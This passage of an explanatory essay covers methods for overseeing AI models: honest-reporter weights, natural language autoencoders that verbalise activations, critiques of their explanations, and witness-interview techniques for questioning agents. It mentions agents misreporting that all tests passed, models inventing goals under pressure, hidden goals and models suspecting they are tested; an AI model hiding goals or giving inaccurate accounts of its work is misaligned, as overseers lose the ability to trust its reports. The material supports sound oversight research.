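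*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate honest reporter for confessions. The reporter is a small set of additional weights that the software switches off during normal work, so developers can make it as cautious as they like without changing how the main model behaves. The same comparison with an outside reader would show whether the reporter has any knowledge the outside reader lacks.

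### Turning activations into text

Another method reads a model's activations without relying on the model to answer honestly. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the method roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record an activation vector *h* from a layer about two thirds of the way through a model.
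2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word and writes four or five short phrases about it.
3. A shortened copy, called the reconstructor, reads only these phrases and produces a vector *r*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring *r* closer to *h*.

If *m* is the average activation, the method's score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *r*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

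The double bars denote the length of a vector, so ‖*h* − *r*‖ is the distance between the original and the reconstruction. A score of 1 means the reconstructor recovers every activation exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always producing the average. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text preceding each activation, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

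The method has produced some useful leads. In one test, a model ignored the result from a rigged tool and gave its own earlier answer. The verbalizer's text indicated that the model was using a stored answer, and tracing its activations confirmed this. In another case, the text suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user to be Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies.

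Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without explaining it. In their example, a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the state. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the score, and replacing it with a false explanation might barely lower it. A good score therefore supports the claim about which state is active but not the claim about what the state does.

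Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more harm than removing false ones, but the results were noisy. The test covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with that text. The rate of invented details stayed flat as training continued, which suggests that better reconstruction didn't make the verbalizer more truthful.

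They advise readers to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld agree but point out that confirmation is hardest in the cases that matter most. Researchers can confirm that a model used a stored answer, but they have no independent record of whether it believed that someone was testing it, or of a hidden goal that nobody deliberately trained into it.

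The objection rests on an idealised example, and in practice an explanation may often help the reconstructor. But Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools didn't help a predictor. They found an explicitly stated cause in the descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld suggest testing explanations by editing them. If changing a phrase doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the score is no evidence for that phrase. If the vector does change, researchers can add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the phrase implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model that was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and added the difference, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

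A successful edit can have more than one explanation. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of how a task treated even numbers changed the model's choices. The researchers took this as evidence of what the model had believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the numbers added in the edit might have acted like a new instruction.

### How to question a model

People who interview witnesses commonly learn to begin with open questions and avoid suggesting answers. They also try to keep one account from influencing another, and they compare these accounts with physical evidence. According to Šekrst and Geld, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon held that people can report what they were attending to during a task more reliably than they can explain why they reached a decision.

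Asking for an explanation can also affect performance on the task. A review of 94 studies found that thinking aloud without further instructions had no detectable effect on people's accuracy on average, but asking them to describe or explain their thinking changed how well they did. Models are only loosely comparable to people, but overseers might likewise ask an agent what it did and saw before asking why.

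Researchers have tried some of these practices on models more thoroughly than others.

| Practice | Evidence from models |
|---|---|
| Begin with open questions | Researchers have used open questions, but no test of asking them first has turned up |
| Don't suggest an answer | Tested, and some models accept false suggestions about their own choices |
| Use fresh contexts | Partly tested, since hiding a model's first answer makes it less consistent |
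| Write down a prediction before asking | Only proposed for interviews |
| Check the answer against a record | Tested widely on coding agents |

An open question can direct a model's attention to possible faults without naming one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, asked models whether their last response had contained any inaccurate statements or left out key facts. A question like "Did you forget to run the tests?" names the fault and implies that it happened.

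In the study of secret habits, the most forceful prompt produced more true admissions than any other, but it also led a model with no secret to make up a goal. An auditor could begin with a neutral prompt and increase the pressure only in later, separate conversations. The auditor could also ask the same questions of a similar model with no known secret, to see which admissions the prompt itself tends to produce.

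It is easier to question models in a fresh context than people, because people remember their earlier interviews. An overseer can save an agent's session when the work ends, make several copies and ask one question in each. Every copy has the record of the work, and no answer can influence another. A completely new session would suit questions about stable habits, but not about a particular job, because it would contain no record of the work.

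Before questioning the agent, the overseer could show the task to a colleague or another model, ask what the agent will probably report, and write down the prediction as an observer baseline. If the agent then reports something the prediction didn't include, the overseer has a specific claim to look for in the log.

The programmer could combine several of these practices after her agent reports that all tests passed. She could write down what she expects it to say and make two copies of the session. She could then ask one copy "What did you check, and what did you find?" and the other "Which tests failed?" If only the second copy names a failed test, either it invented the failure in response to her question or the first copy left it out. She can search the log for that test.
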